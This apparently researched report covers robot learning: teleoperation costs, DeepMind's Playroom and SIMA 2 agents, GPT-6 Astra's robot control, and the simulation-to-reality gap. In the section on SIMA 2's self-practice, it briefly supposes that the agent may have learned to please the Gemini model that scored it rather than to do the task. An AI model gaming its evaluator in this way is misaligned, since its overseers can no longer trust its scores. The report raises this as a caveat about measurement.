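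A robot lab has to pay for more than the arm. OpenAI's hand sat inside a frame with 16 motion-tracking cameras and three ordinary cameras. Andrychowicz and colleagues call breakages one of their main challenges. The joint that tilts the wrist up and down failed most often, and repairs sometimes changed how the hand behaved, so they had to take their measurements at different times. Bugs were also harder to find than in a simulator. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) reports that one engineer kept getting better results than colleagues who ran the same policy, because the engineer's faster laptop hid a timing error.

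Recordings from a real robot can also go out of date. OpenAI found that common changes to the set-up easily made its real images useless for training. After a camera is moved, a simulator can render a new set of images, but somebody has to record the real ones again.

Cheaper arms can't bring the cost of teleoperation below the cost of the operator, because each recording needs a person. If an operator costs $30 an hour and a robot lasts 2,000 hours, an hour of recording costs $230 with the PR2 (of which $200 is the robot), $60 with two arms at $30,000 each, and $33 with two arms at $3,000 each. At $33 an hour, the 100 million hours that Yao thinks robots may need would cost $3.3 billion, assuming every recorded hour is usable and nobody is paid to tidy up between attempts.

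By this estimate, an hour of teleoperation costs roughly 8,000 times as much as an hour of OpenAI's simulated practice. The hours aren't equally useful, however, because a person might show a robot how to shelve 60 cups in an hour of teleoperation, while an untrained policy may spend its first simulated hours failing to shelve any.

Cheap arms make the biggest difference when nobody has to steer them. If one attendant at $30 an hour looks after 14 arms, as might have been possible in Google's grasping experiment, labour costs about $2 per robot-hour. A $3,000 arm that lasts 2,000 hours adds $1.50. These costs favour Levine's plan to let robots collect experience while they work.

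Cheaper robots also make the physical version of OpenAI's experiment less impractical. At the PR2's price, 525 robots would cost $210 million. At $3,000 each, they would cost about $1.6 million, which a well-funded company could afford, though a $3,000 arm is a much simpler machine than a five-fingered hand. The company would also need repair staff, because if each robot broke down once every 500 hours, one would break down about every hour.

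## Whether agents trained in virtual worlds gain general abilities

Easily gathered experience is useful only if an agent learns something general from it. An agent that can handle new requests in a familiar world may still fail in a new one, and an agent that can handle new games may be no better at anything else. DeepMind's experiments provide the best evidence on virtual worlds. They began in one simulated room in 2020 and had spread to ten training environments by 2025. In September 2026, researchers added a different kind of evidence when they found that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra could control robots.

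### Two years in the Playroom

In DeepMind's Playroom recordings, one person (the setter) received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something", looked around the room, and made the request to the other person (the solver) in their own words. They had two minutes. The group wrote 24 basic prompts, with up to ten optional additions, and the setters turned them into 320,144 different requests.

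*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports 610,608 episodes, or about two years of interaction. The episodes average 55 seconds and add up to 389 days, so the two-year total seems to count both players' time. The paper notes that this total roughly matches the hours a child needs to become fluent in speech. The comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because the recordings contain only about 550 different words.

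The agent started with behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, which trains it to predict the person's next action. The group's reason to expect this to work is a result called the performance difference lemma:

V(π\*) − V(π) = Σₛ π\*(s) Σₐ [ π\*(a | s) − π(a | s) ] Q(s, a)

Here π\* is the expert, π is the agent, and V is the average score each achieves. π\*(s) is how often the expert gets into situation s, and the square bracket compares how often the expert and the agent choose action a there. Q is the score the agent gets if it takes action a and then continues as it normally would. If the agent chooses every action as often as the expert, the brackets are all zero and so is the difference in score.

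Agents trained to copy people do so imperfectly, and how much an error lowers an agent's success rate depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a person always picks up a cup cleanly, but the agent knocks it over 5% of the time. If the agent can recover from nine in ten of these errors, its success rate falls by half a percentage point. If it can't recover from any, the rate falls by five points. People seldom knock cups over, so recordings of them contain few recoveries for the agent to copy.

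The group therefore let its agents interact with each other and gave them a learned reward. A second network learned to distinguish the agents' behaviour from people's, and the agents received more reward when it failed. The group also added auxiliary losses, which are extra prediction tasks that train a network to connect images with text. Comparisons of agents with and without these parts showed that both the interactive training and the auxiliary losses improved behaviour beyond what cloning alone achieved.

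Measuring that improvement was itself a research problem. In one recorded episode, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table, and the solver lifted a blue keyboard it found there. The group counts this as a success, which seems right, but a program that checked whether the aeroplane had left the floor would have recorded a failure. Writing a correct check for each of the 320,144 requests would also have been impractical.

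The accuracy of the agent's predictions is easy to compute but can be badly misleading. A setter typed about one message per episode. An agent that acts 15 times a second and never types would match the setter's typing at about 824 of the 825 steps in an average episode, but would be useless as a setter. So the group combined scripted tests with ratings from people who watched videos of the agents or played with them live. It then trained models to predict those ratings. The models' predictions agreed well with people's judgements, so the group could rate a new agent without recruiting people again.

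The agents could also do things that weren't in their recordings. This generality is modest, since the rooms all came from the same generator and the requests drew on the same few hundred words. In 2022 the group trained agents on human feedback, a step it had postponed. People marked the moments when an agent moved towards or away from its goal. The group then trained a reward model on these marks, and reinforcement learning on that reward improved the agents, including in live sessions.

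### From one room to ten worlds

SIMA 1, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, was a single agent that followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in many 3D games. SIMA 2, which followed in 2025, uses the same interface of screen, keyboard and mouse and gets no hidden information from the game. This interface suits a test of generality because nobody has to write a new list of commands for each game.

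SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 mainly in being built on Gemini. SIMA 1 had a pretrained vision system but learned language from scratch, so it understood only the vocabulary in its annotated gameplay. SIMA 2 starts as Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model that can also process images. It is then trained on recordings of people in seven commercial games and three research worlds, mixed with ordinary Gemini training data so that it keeps its other abilities. Gemini Pro, a larger model, wrote reasoning and dialogue to accompany the actions in a smaller set of examples. Finally, SIMA 2 is trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

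*SIMA 2* reports that in the ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as people who know the games. The tests are fairly strict, and some require the agent to stand still after finishing to show that it recognizes that the task is complete. But the people worked under the agents' time limits, some as short as three seconds, and often failed because they weren't paying attention yet or the connection lagged. They did better without the limits. SIMA 2 is still weak at combat and gathering resources.

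The more interesting tests used two games that SIMA 2 had never trained on: ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, and Minecraft. The Minecraft test had 50 tasks, each with 15 starting conditions. SIMA 1 completed only two of the tasks, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time. SIMA 2's average success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's in both games.

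People who knew video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA succeeded on about 19% and 32% of first attempts respectively, on a smaller selection of tasks. SIMA 2 looks respectable by comparison, but people do worst on their first attempts. They pick up the basics of a game within two or three tasks, so the researchers had trouble measuring beginners at all. SIMA 2 has a short memory and needs further training to improve like that, and learning a new game in a few minutes is a large part of what most people would call general ability.

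Minecraft wasn't entirely new to SIMA 2, because the underlying Gemini model already contained a good deal of information about the game. ASKA, released in an early version in June 2024, is the cleaner test of performance in an unfamiliar game. The researchers also tested SIMA 2 on The Gunk, a game about vacuuming slime off a planet. Following a person's instructions, it completed the first 15 to 20 minutes. It inferred from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it had to keep the mouse button down.

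SIMA 2 could also walk to named landmarks in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3 generated. The researchers call this a proof of concept for generalising to more realistic environments, possibly including the physical world. It is good evidence that the agent can recognise things in realistic scenes, but weak evidence that its skills would transfer to a robot, because the agent still moved by pressing keys and never had to balance or grip anything. The paper reports no tests on a physical robot.

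### Practice without people

When SIMA 2 practises on its own in a new game, one Gemini model suggests a task that looks achievable from where the agent is. SIMA 2 tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. The skills it learned included putting out a campfire. In a further experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks, focusing practice on skills that advance the game. The resulting agent, following a person's instructions, got as far as building a shelter within an hour.

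The scores should be treated with some caution because Gemini provided both the training reward and the final score. Part of the gain could come from the agent learning to do what Gemini scores highly. The shelter is better evidence, since appearing purposeful on video isn't enough to build one.

SIMA 2 practised mainly navigation tasks in cities generated by Genie 3. Its scores in the cities often rose by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. The result is small but close to what advocates of virtual worlds hoped for, because practice in one kind of world helped in another.

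### How much came from the games

SIMA 2 combines a pretrained language model with training in virtual worlds, so its success could come from either. Three of the agents in the paper allow a rough comparison.

| Agent | Gemini pretraining | Gameplay training | In the ten training environments | Minecraft tasks completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | Yes | No | 3.2% success | No figure |
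| SIMA 1 | No | Yes | About half of SIMA 2's success rate | 2 |
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Yes | Close to people under the same time limits | 26 |

Gemini Pro also did badly without gameplay training, with a success rate of 7.0%. *SIMA 2* concludes that pretraining on language and images doesn't make models competent in such worlds, and that they need specific training.

The low scores could also come from trouble with the controls. A model that knows it should walk to the campfire, but not how far to move the mouse to turn around, would fail just as often as one that can't recognise a campfire. The researchers put considerable effort into the prompts, but a prompt can't easily convey how the mouse responds in ten different games. So training on gameplay may mostly have taught SIMA 2 to work the controls.

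The results in unfamiliar games fit this reading. SIMA 1 had learned about campfires from gameplay but struggled to find one in ASKA, where they look different. SIMA 2 found one and reported that it had. It also follows instructions in French, German, Mandarin and emoji, although its gameplay training used only English instructions, so those abilities must have come from Gemini. SIMA 2 also trained on an additional game and with a different procedure, so comparing it with SIMA 1 doesn't isolate Gemini's effect. Still, much of SIMA 2's skill seems to come from the games, while Gemini seems to account for much of its generality.

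Kiela and colleagues hoped that experience in a virtual world would make an agent more intelligent in general. The SIMA 2 paper reports that, after training, the agent scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. These are relative changes, so a model that had scored 60% on the science test would drop to about 48%.

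The agent keeps most of its reasoning ability, as the researchers wanted to show, whereas some robot models lose the ability to converse at all. The researchers call the losses modest, but the lower scores should slightly disappoint anyone who expects virtual worlds to produce general intelligence. The drop may not mean much, since training a small model on almost anything narrow tends to erode its other skills. Graduate-level science questions are also unlikely to show the benefits of playing Valheim. Questions about spatial reasoning and everyday physics would be a fairer test.

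### General ability without a body

The strongest version of the embodiment thesis is that an agent can't become generally intelligent without its own experience of perceiving and acting. A weaker version is that such experience helps. The weakest is only that an agent needs it for physical skills, which hardly anyone would have disputed before 2026.

The claim that general abilities require training in 3D worlds now looks doubtful, because language models have become very capable although their makers have disclosed little or no such training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

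A defender of the thesis could reply that the model inherits experience at second hand, because people with bodies wrote the text it learned from. That may be true, but the case for putting agents in virtual worlds requires that the agent itself needs a body, not just that somebody does.

A better reply is that Astra acts as well as reads text. OpenAI describes it as the best model in the world at using computers. When it works on a desktop, it looks at the screen, moves the mouse and sees what happens, much as SIMA 2 does in a game. A spreadsheet isn't a 3D environment, but it keeps a state that changes when the agent acts. An advocate of virtual worlds might say that the AI companies have adopted the idea after all, with desktop software in place of 3D worlds. If so, the disagreement is mainly about whether agents need to act in three dimensions.

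Moravec's paradox supports the weakest form of the thesis, since chess has proved easier for machines than clearing a table. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who described the paradox in 1988, attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities feel effortless to us even though they depend on complex machinery. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because we aren't very good at it.

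A more mundane explanation for Moravec's paradox is a lack of training data. The web is full of proofs and legal summaries but has almost no record of how hard a hand presses on a cup. If this is the cause, the paradox should fade as companies collect more recordings of physical tasks, but it should persist longer if, as Moravec argued, the problem itself is hard. A third possibility is that a capable enough general model can work out physical tasks with very few recordings, and Astra is the first model to make that seem plausible.

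### GPT-6 Astra and the red block

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at the company, connected it to a robot arm that cost about $150, supplied some paintbrushes, and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026) describes the fifth attempt as astonishingly good in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

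Astra receives camera images and outputs the position the gripper should move to. Ordinary software then calculates the joint angles. Google trained a language model to produce gripper positions in 2023, but that took 130,000 robot demonstrations. Astra did it without any known training on the tasks in question.

Astra's success varies widely with the task. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Astra can see that a round piece goes into a round hole, but it has trouble with the last few millimetres, where the piece catches on the edge and a person would feel it and wiggle it into place.

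Earlier models had some of this ability. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but could do real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *CaP-Bench* reports that leading models had "meaningful" success at writing programs to control robots, again without training on the specific tasks. Astra continues this trend, although the size of the jump surprised people in the field. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra had "kind of shocked people" but was currently not very useful.

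The largest evaluation so far is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which covers 12 simulated benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups. Astra succeeded on 81.9% of RoboDojo, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, and on 87.3% of a benchmark for robot hands. Both results are well above the best published ones.

Astra had a lot of help in reaching those figures. Before each test, it studied successful demonstrations of the task and prepared notes, reference movements and small programs for itself. Its network didn't change, but this is still a form of training on the task. It also had up to ten times the usual number of steps, which let it try again after mistakes. On RoboDojo the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, which would have been around 27% with the normal limit.

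On four tasks from SIMPLE, a benchmark for simulated humanoids, Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time without demonstrations and 90.8% with them, both within the normal step limit. The 70.8% rate is high for a model with no training on these tasks. A year earlier, the untrained Gemini models had reached only 3.2% and 7.0% in games. Games and robot benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but Astra's result makes it harder to argue that pretraining alone can't produce competent action.

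*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that on real robots, Astra was good at picking things up from a table but poor at handling cloth, making precise contact and completing long tasks. Astra could no longer rely on extra attempts to succeed, because a robot that keeps trying can damage itself or run out of time. It did move the camera deliberately to get a better view, which roboticists have long wanted robots to do.

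*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robot company Galbot, found a similar pattern. Astra scored 92% on a navigation benchmark that gives routes in words and 82% on one that requires finding objects, though it took long detours while searching. It struggled to coordinate a hand's fingers around an object. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) summarises another evaluation similarly, citing strengths in understanding the task and limits in precise control.

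Real-robot data still seems to supply something that Astra lacks. The Galbot team paired Astra with π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model trained on robot recordings, and the pair succeeded on 48% of a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 attempts, the pair used 625 million tokens (the units of text and images that a language model processes), against 1.13 billion for Astra alone. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a rough price of a dollar per million tokens for its own runs. At that price, an attempt costs about $12 with π0.5 and $23 without it, more than it would cost to pay a person to put a cup on a shelf.

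*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a smaller, cheaper test on a real two-armed robot, at about $5 an attempt. Astra picked out the right object 90% of the time when it watched the cameras and steered the arms itself, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. In a test meant to be easier, Astra had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in words, and it succeeded only 25% of the time. The list seems to have kept Astra from using what it could see, which somewhat weakens the case for simulators that give the agent a short list of commands. The test comes from a company that sells training data, and it used only one set-up.

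Speed is the most obvious obstacle. Astra pauses for seconds between movements. When somebody let it directly control a four-legged robot's walk, at 50 commands a second, it couldn't keep up and lasted five seconds. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that the model is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need a small model of its own in case the connection drops.

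Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that OpenAI has nevertheless disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its general research and product groups. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build robot control on Sora, the company's video generator, but they changed their minds when general models proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reads the move as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

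OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is weaker evidence than it looks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, cites an NVIDIA study in which an agent running Astra scored 74.8% on a simulated benchmark, against 51.0% for specialised robot models. He doubts that such scores carry over to real use. He also cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those places that no general dataset contains.

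### What Astra learned from

Astra's implications for virtual worlds depend on how it learned to control robots. Vedder writes that it can control robots on basic tasks without further training because its pretraining included both first-person video of people and teleoperation recordings, a first for a publicly released model of images and text. If he is right, Astra is a success for real-world data and supports Levine's position.

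The claim about Astra's training is unconfirmed. Vedder cites a source for what Astra can do, but gives no separate source for what went into its training. OpenAI's launch announcement mentions neither robots nor recordings of this kind. The company's account to Shao also fits the claim rather poorly. It describes Astra's use on robots as something it found out about during the year, but it would presumably have expected this if it had deliberately trained the model to control robots. Still, OpenAI had been running a robotics team since 2024 and must have had some recordings, which it could have added to the training data without expecting much.

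The other possible explanation is that Astra picked up spatial skill elsewhere. OpenAI's launch demonstrations included 3D models that Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission, and Williams attributes people's interest in trying it on robots to these 3D models. To put a gear in the right place inside a transmission, Astra has to keep track of positions in three dimensions. Putting a block into a bowl mostly requires the same skill, but that skill doesn't help much when a puzzle piece sticks. This explanation would fit Astra's pattern of successes and failures quite well.

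It would also give advocates of virtual worlds an argument. Design software shows a 3D scene, changes it when the agent acts and lets the agent look at the result from another angle. If Astra learned about space by practising in such programs, rather than from finished drawings and text, it learned in a kind of virtual world, though one without gravity or anyone to talk to.

### The same model with and without

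Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of the same model on different things. They would start with one pretrained model, give each copy the same amount of additional computation, and vary only the data:

| Copy | Additional training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| A | More text and images | The benefit of more training of any kind |
| B | Videos of gameplay, without the key presses | The benefit of watching 3D worlds |
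| C | The same gameplay with the key presses, then practice in the games | The benefit of acting in them |
| D | Recordings of real robots, with their commands | The benefit of real physical data |

All four copies would then take the same tests in games none of them had seen, on questions about space and physics, and on a real robot. Before each test, every copy should get the same few examples of how the controls work. Otherwise copies A and B could fail just because they don't know the controls, which may be why the untrained Gemini models failed.

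If acting in virtual worlds teaches something general, copy C should beat copies A and B on the robot as well as in the games. If it teaches mainly the controls, C's lead in the games should shrink once the others have seen the examples, and C should have no lead on the robot. If Levine is right, D should do best on the robot, and C's advantage over A there should shrink when researchers repeat the experiment with a stronger starting model.

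The robot tests would take little time. Distinguishing a copy with a 60% success rate from one with a 50% success rate takes about 390 attempts with each. At two minutes per attempt, testing four copies would take 52 hours on one robot. Training the copies would take far more resources, but Google DeepMind already has the gameplay recordings, a family of pretrained models and a robotics group.

A simpler experiment could use games alone. Researchers could train copies of SIMA 2 on one, three and seven games, with the same total hours of play, and test each copy in ASKA. If success in ASKA keeps rising with the number of games, some of the improvement over SIMA 1 that seems to come from Gemini is due to the variety of worlds. If training on one game works as well as training on seven, the agent probably only needed to learn the keyboard controls.

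## Why behaviour learned in simulation fails on robots, and what narrows the gap

For a policy π, the gap is the return it earns in simulation minus the return it earns on the robot:

Gap(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a policy for OpenAI's robot hand by counting how many times in a row the hand could turn a block to a requested position, up to a limit of 50. In 2018 the policy averaged 43.4 turns in simulation and 18.8 on the real hand.

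*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls the absolute value of this shortfall the "performance gap" and uses "reality gap" for the mismatches between the simulator and the world. The distinction matters because an engineer can reduce the shortfall without making the simulator more accurate, by training a policy that tolerates the mismatches.

### Where the mismatches come from

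Simple renderers assume a perfect pinhole camera, but real lenses flare and distort, and many cameras read an image row by row, which skews anything that moves quickly. Lighting also changes during the day. OpenAI's team found it helped to put a white background behind the robot hand and wipe the block between trials.

Simulated sensor noise is usually simpler than real sensor noise. Many simulators add random errors of the same typical size to every reading, whereas a real depth camera gets less accurate with distance and often returns no reading at the edges of objects. OpenAI's robot hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but Andrychowicz and colleagues didn't use them. Each sensor measured the pressure of fluid in a small balloon, and that pressure also varied with temperature and atmospheric pressure. A simulator can easily detect that a finger is touching the block, but predicting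 the sensor's reading is much harder.

Contact is even harder to simulate. When a finger presses on a cup, both surfaces deform a little, and the cup may stick, slip or come loose. To save computing time, simulators replace all this with a few contact points, simplified friction and springs. These shortcuts can produce unstable grasps and forces that don't exist in reality. Simulations of soft objects are even less accurate, since most robot simulators treat every object as rigid. Real robot arms also bend and vibrate under load.

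Real motors respond to commands with a delay that simulations often leave out. Many also have backlash, which is slack in the gears or tendons that the motor must take up before the joint moves. A draining battery lowers the force a motor can produce, and the manufacturer's software may filter commands in undisclosed ways. OpenAI's policy chose a new action every 80 milliseconds. If a command arrives one step late, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 4 centimetres in the meantime.

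A simulator also advances time in steps. OpenAI's physics engine used steps of 8 milliseconds, and a finger moving at half a metre per second travels 4 millimetres in that time. The finger can be clear of the block at one step and well inside it at the next, and the engine then has to push it out. Shorter steps reduce the problem but need more computing.

Simulations leave out some features of the real world. Simulated people, where there are any, tend to follow set paths, and simulated rooms are cleaner than real ones. On OpenAI's real robot hand, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole, which the simulated hand didn't have.

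### Why training makes it worse

Training searches for whatever raises the score in simulation, including simulator errors that make the task easier. A program written without the simulator would run into these errors only by accident. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) cites a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the best solutions found in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models badly. For example, MuJoCo lets solid shapes sink slightly into each other, so a policy might learn to lift a cup by wedging a fingertip into its wall.

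The policy that scores best in simulation tends to do worse on the robot, even if the simulator's errors average out to zero. Suppose a researcher tries 100 policies that would each succeed half the time on the robot. The simulator's estimate of each success rate is off by a random amount, typically 10 percentage points, and is as likely to be too low as too high. The best-scoring policy will score about 75% in simulation and still succeed half the time on the robot. With only ten policies, the best would score about 65%, so the gap grows as the researcher tries more policies.

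Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. If a policy with parameters θ trains on n simulators with different physical settings ξ₁ to ξₙ, the bias is

E[ max_θ (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ, ξᵢ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the best policy's apparent score on the sampled simulators, and the right-hand side is the best average score any policy could achieve across all possible settings. The estimate becomes less optimistic as n grows. Muratore and colleagues used this to decide when to stop training. On real hardware, their policies then balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart.

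The proof treats the real robot as another sample from the same range of simulators, so it applies when the simulated friction value is wrong but not when the simulation leaves out a screw hole.

### How large the gap can get

A result called the simulation lemma limits the gap. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε in total variation. This means that for any event, such as the cup slipping, the two probabilities are never more than ε apart. With discount γ, the standard bound is

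| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If ε is 0.001, the returns can differ by at most 9.9. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound is too pessimistic. Its proof lets the simulator misplace another ε of the probability at every step, so with ε = 0.01 the simulated and real futures may have nothing in common after 100 steps. In fact, at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability still agrees after t steps, or 37% after 100. Adding up the possible loss at each step gives

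| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

The limits become 9.0 and 49.7. No tighter formula is possible without further assumptions, because some cases reach the limit exactly. For example, a robot might earn 1 point for every step it holds a cup. In the simulator the cup never slips, but in reality it has a 1% chance of slipping and breaking at each step. The simulated return is 100 and the real one is about 50.3, a difference of about 49.7.

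That limit compares the same policy in simulation and on the robot. A laboratory also wants to know how much worse its simulator-trained policy is than the best possible policy for the robot, and the limit on that gap is twice as large. With a 1% error per step, the trained policy could fall short by up to 99.5 points out of 100, so even the better formula gives only a weak guarantee.

Policies usually do much better than this, partly because total variation ignores how small an error is. If the simulator always puts the cup a tenth of a millimetre from where it really lands, ε is 1, its largest possible value, although the error would affect hardly any task.

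Robots can also recover. If the cup survives its fall and the robot has a one in ten chance of picking it up at each later step, the real return is about 92 instead of 50.

The worst case also assumes that the simulator is equally wrong everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator. If the error is 0.1 in 1% of those situations and zero in the rest, this version limits the difference to 19.8 points. Lobel and Parr's formula would have to use an error of 0.1 for every situation, which would allow a difference of up to 91 points.

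A simulator's average accuracy helps only if the policy stays in situations the simulator models well, and training may push it towards those modelled poorly. Roboticists therefore often penalise large or jerky movements, which tend to be harder to simulate. Sometimes they also restrict the robot itself. OpenAI's robot hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down. A policy trained with that joint locked turned the block a median of 28.5 times on the real hand, compared with 13 for the policy trained with the joint free, though the team tested the two at different times.

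### Measuring the robot

The most direct remedy is system identification, which fits the simulator's parameters θ to measurements of the real machine. Andrychowicz and colleagues worked one finger at a time, moving each to its limits and then back and forth, which gave them a few minutes of recordings. They then replayed the same commands in the simulator and adjusted one parameter at a time, including stiffness, friction and backlash, to bring the simulated joint angles after one second as close as possible to the real ones. A year later OpenAI also modelled how the joints at the end of each finger move together. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the new model and calibration improved performance significantly.

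The method fails when different settings produce the same motion. A 400-gram cup with a friction coefficient of 0.3 resists a slow push exactly as much as a 200-gram cup with a coefficient of 0.6. An engineer who picks the wrong pair will have a simulator that gets every push right and the lift wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a way to keep all the plausible settings, using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) p(θ)

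The policy can then train on simulators drawn from this distribution. Computing p(data | θ) exactly is difficult because it would require summing over every path the simulated objects could have taken. Researchers approximate it by sampling or train a neural network to estimate the answer directly.

Sometimes no setting fits. A rigid-body simulator can't reproduce a sponge, whatever numbers an engineer types in. In that case, researchers can train a network g on the simulator's mistakes and add its correction at every step:

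sₜ₊₁ = f_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + g(sₜ, aₜ)

where f_θ is the ordinary simulator, s is the state and a is the action. Aljalbout and colleagues cite uses on fast-flying drones and on a soft arm driven by air pressure. The correction is only trustworthy for movements like those in the recordings, and every fit goes out of date as gears wear and motors heat up.

### Varying the simulator, and what happened to OpenAI's hand

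Domain randomization starts from the assumption that the measurements will be wrong. The policy trains on many versions of the simulator and has to do well on average:

maximise over π: E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

For the 2018 hand, OpenAI multiplied the weight of the block and of the hand's parts by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3, and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. It added noise to the sensors, gave each motor a 50% chance of responding one step late, and occasionally pushed the block in a random direction. It also varied the colours, lights and viewing angles in the camera images.

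Andrychowicz and colleagues then left out one group of variations at a time and tested each resulting policy ten times on the real hand. The median was 13 turns with everything included and 8.5 without sensor noise. It fell to 2 when they removed the varied physics alone, or the added effects such as delay and backlash alone. With no randomization, it was 0. Ten trials are too few to tell whether 13 is really better than 8.5, but the drop to 2 or 0 is probably not luck.

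The policy also needed a memory. Networks without one had medians of 3 and 3.5 and often got stuck. After a network with memory had handled the block for five seconds, the researchers could predict from its internal state, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. So the policy seems to have inferred the properties of its current environment and adjusted to them.

To hold a 300-gram paper cup between two fingers, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.3, but only 2.5 if it is 0.6. If the cup crumples at 4 newtons, no single grip force works across that range. A policy with a memory of earlier slips can start gently and press a little harder after each one. It will still crush the most slippery cups, which no grip force could hold intact.

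Randomization covers only the properties that researchers choose to vary. With an eight-sided prism instead of a block, the hand completed a median of 30 turns in simulation and 5 in reality. With a ball, it never got beyond a few turns. The researchers suspected this was because they hadn't varied anything to do with rolling.

The 2018 result was also fragile. When OpenAI ran the same policy again in 2019, after changing both the hand and the simulation, the median on the robot fell from 13 to 2. A new policy trained with the old ranges did no better. The company therefore automated the choice of ranges:

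1. Start with one simulator, set to the values measured on the robot.
2. Pick one setting, such as friction, and move it to the edge of its current range.
3. Test the policy there. Widen the range if it does well and narrow it if it does badly.
4. Repeat while the policy keeps training on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training on the block, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the block's mass from 23 to 179 grams. The table gives the median number of turns in a row for each policy that *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* compares.

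| Policy | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first tested | 50 | 13 |
| Same policy, tested again in 2019 | 50 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 50 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, small | 15 | 0.5 |
| Automatic ranges, medium | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, large | 50 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, very large | 50 | 12.5 |
| Automatic ranges, largest | 50 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy with hand-chosen ranges, which achieved 1 turn, and the one with large automatic ranges, which achieved 11.5, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. The policy that reached 42 turns also had far more computing power and months of training, so its result can't be attributed to the wider ranges alone.

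However, policies trained from scratch on wide fixed ranges learned much more slowly than policies trained on ranges that grew gradually. OpenAI suspects that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, an untrained policy would get no useful reward at all.

The same method trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, though not reliably. In ten trials, the best policy completed the sequence of moves for a randomly chosen scramble twice, and at least half of it six times. The cube in these trials had sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the policy never completed the sequence and got halfway in two trials. The hand kept working for at least several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or poked it with a plush giraffe, neither of which had been part of its training.

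### Matching the pictures

Vision can fail even more completely than movement. OpenAI trained one network to judge the cube's orientation from rendered images without varying their appearance. Its average error was 4 degrees on rendered images but 129 degrees on real ones, about the same as the 127 degrees expected from random guessing. When the training images were varied, the error was 6.5 degrees on rendered images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

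Visual adaptation uses real images to reduce this difference further. A common version trains two networks against each other. An encoder e turns each image o into a short list of numbers, and a second network D tries to tell from those numbers whether the image was real:

min over e, max over D: E_real[ log D(e(o)) ] + E_sim[ log(1 − D(e(o))) ]

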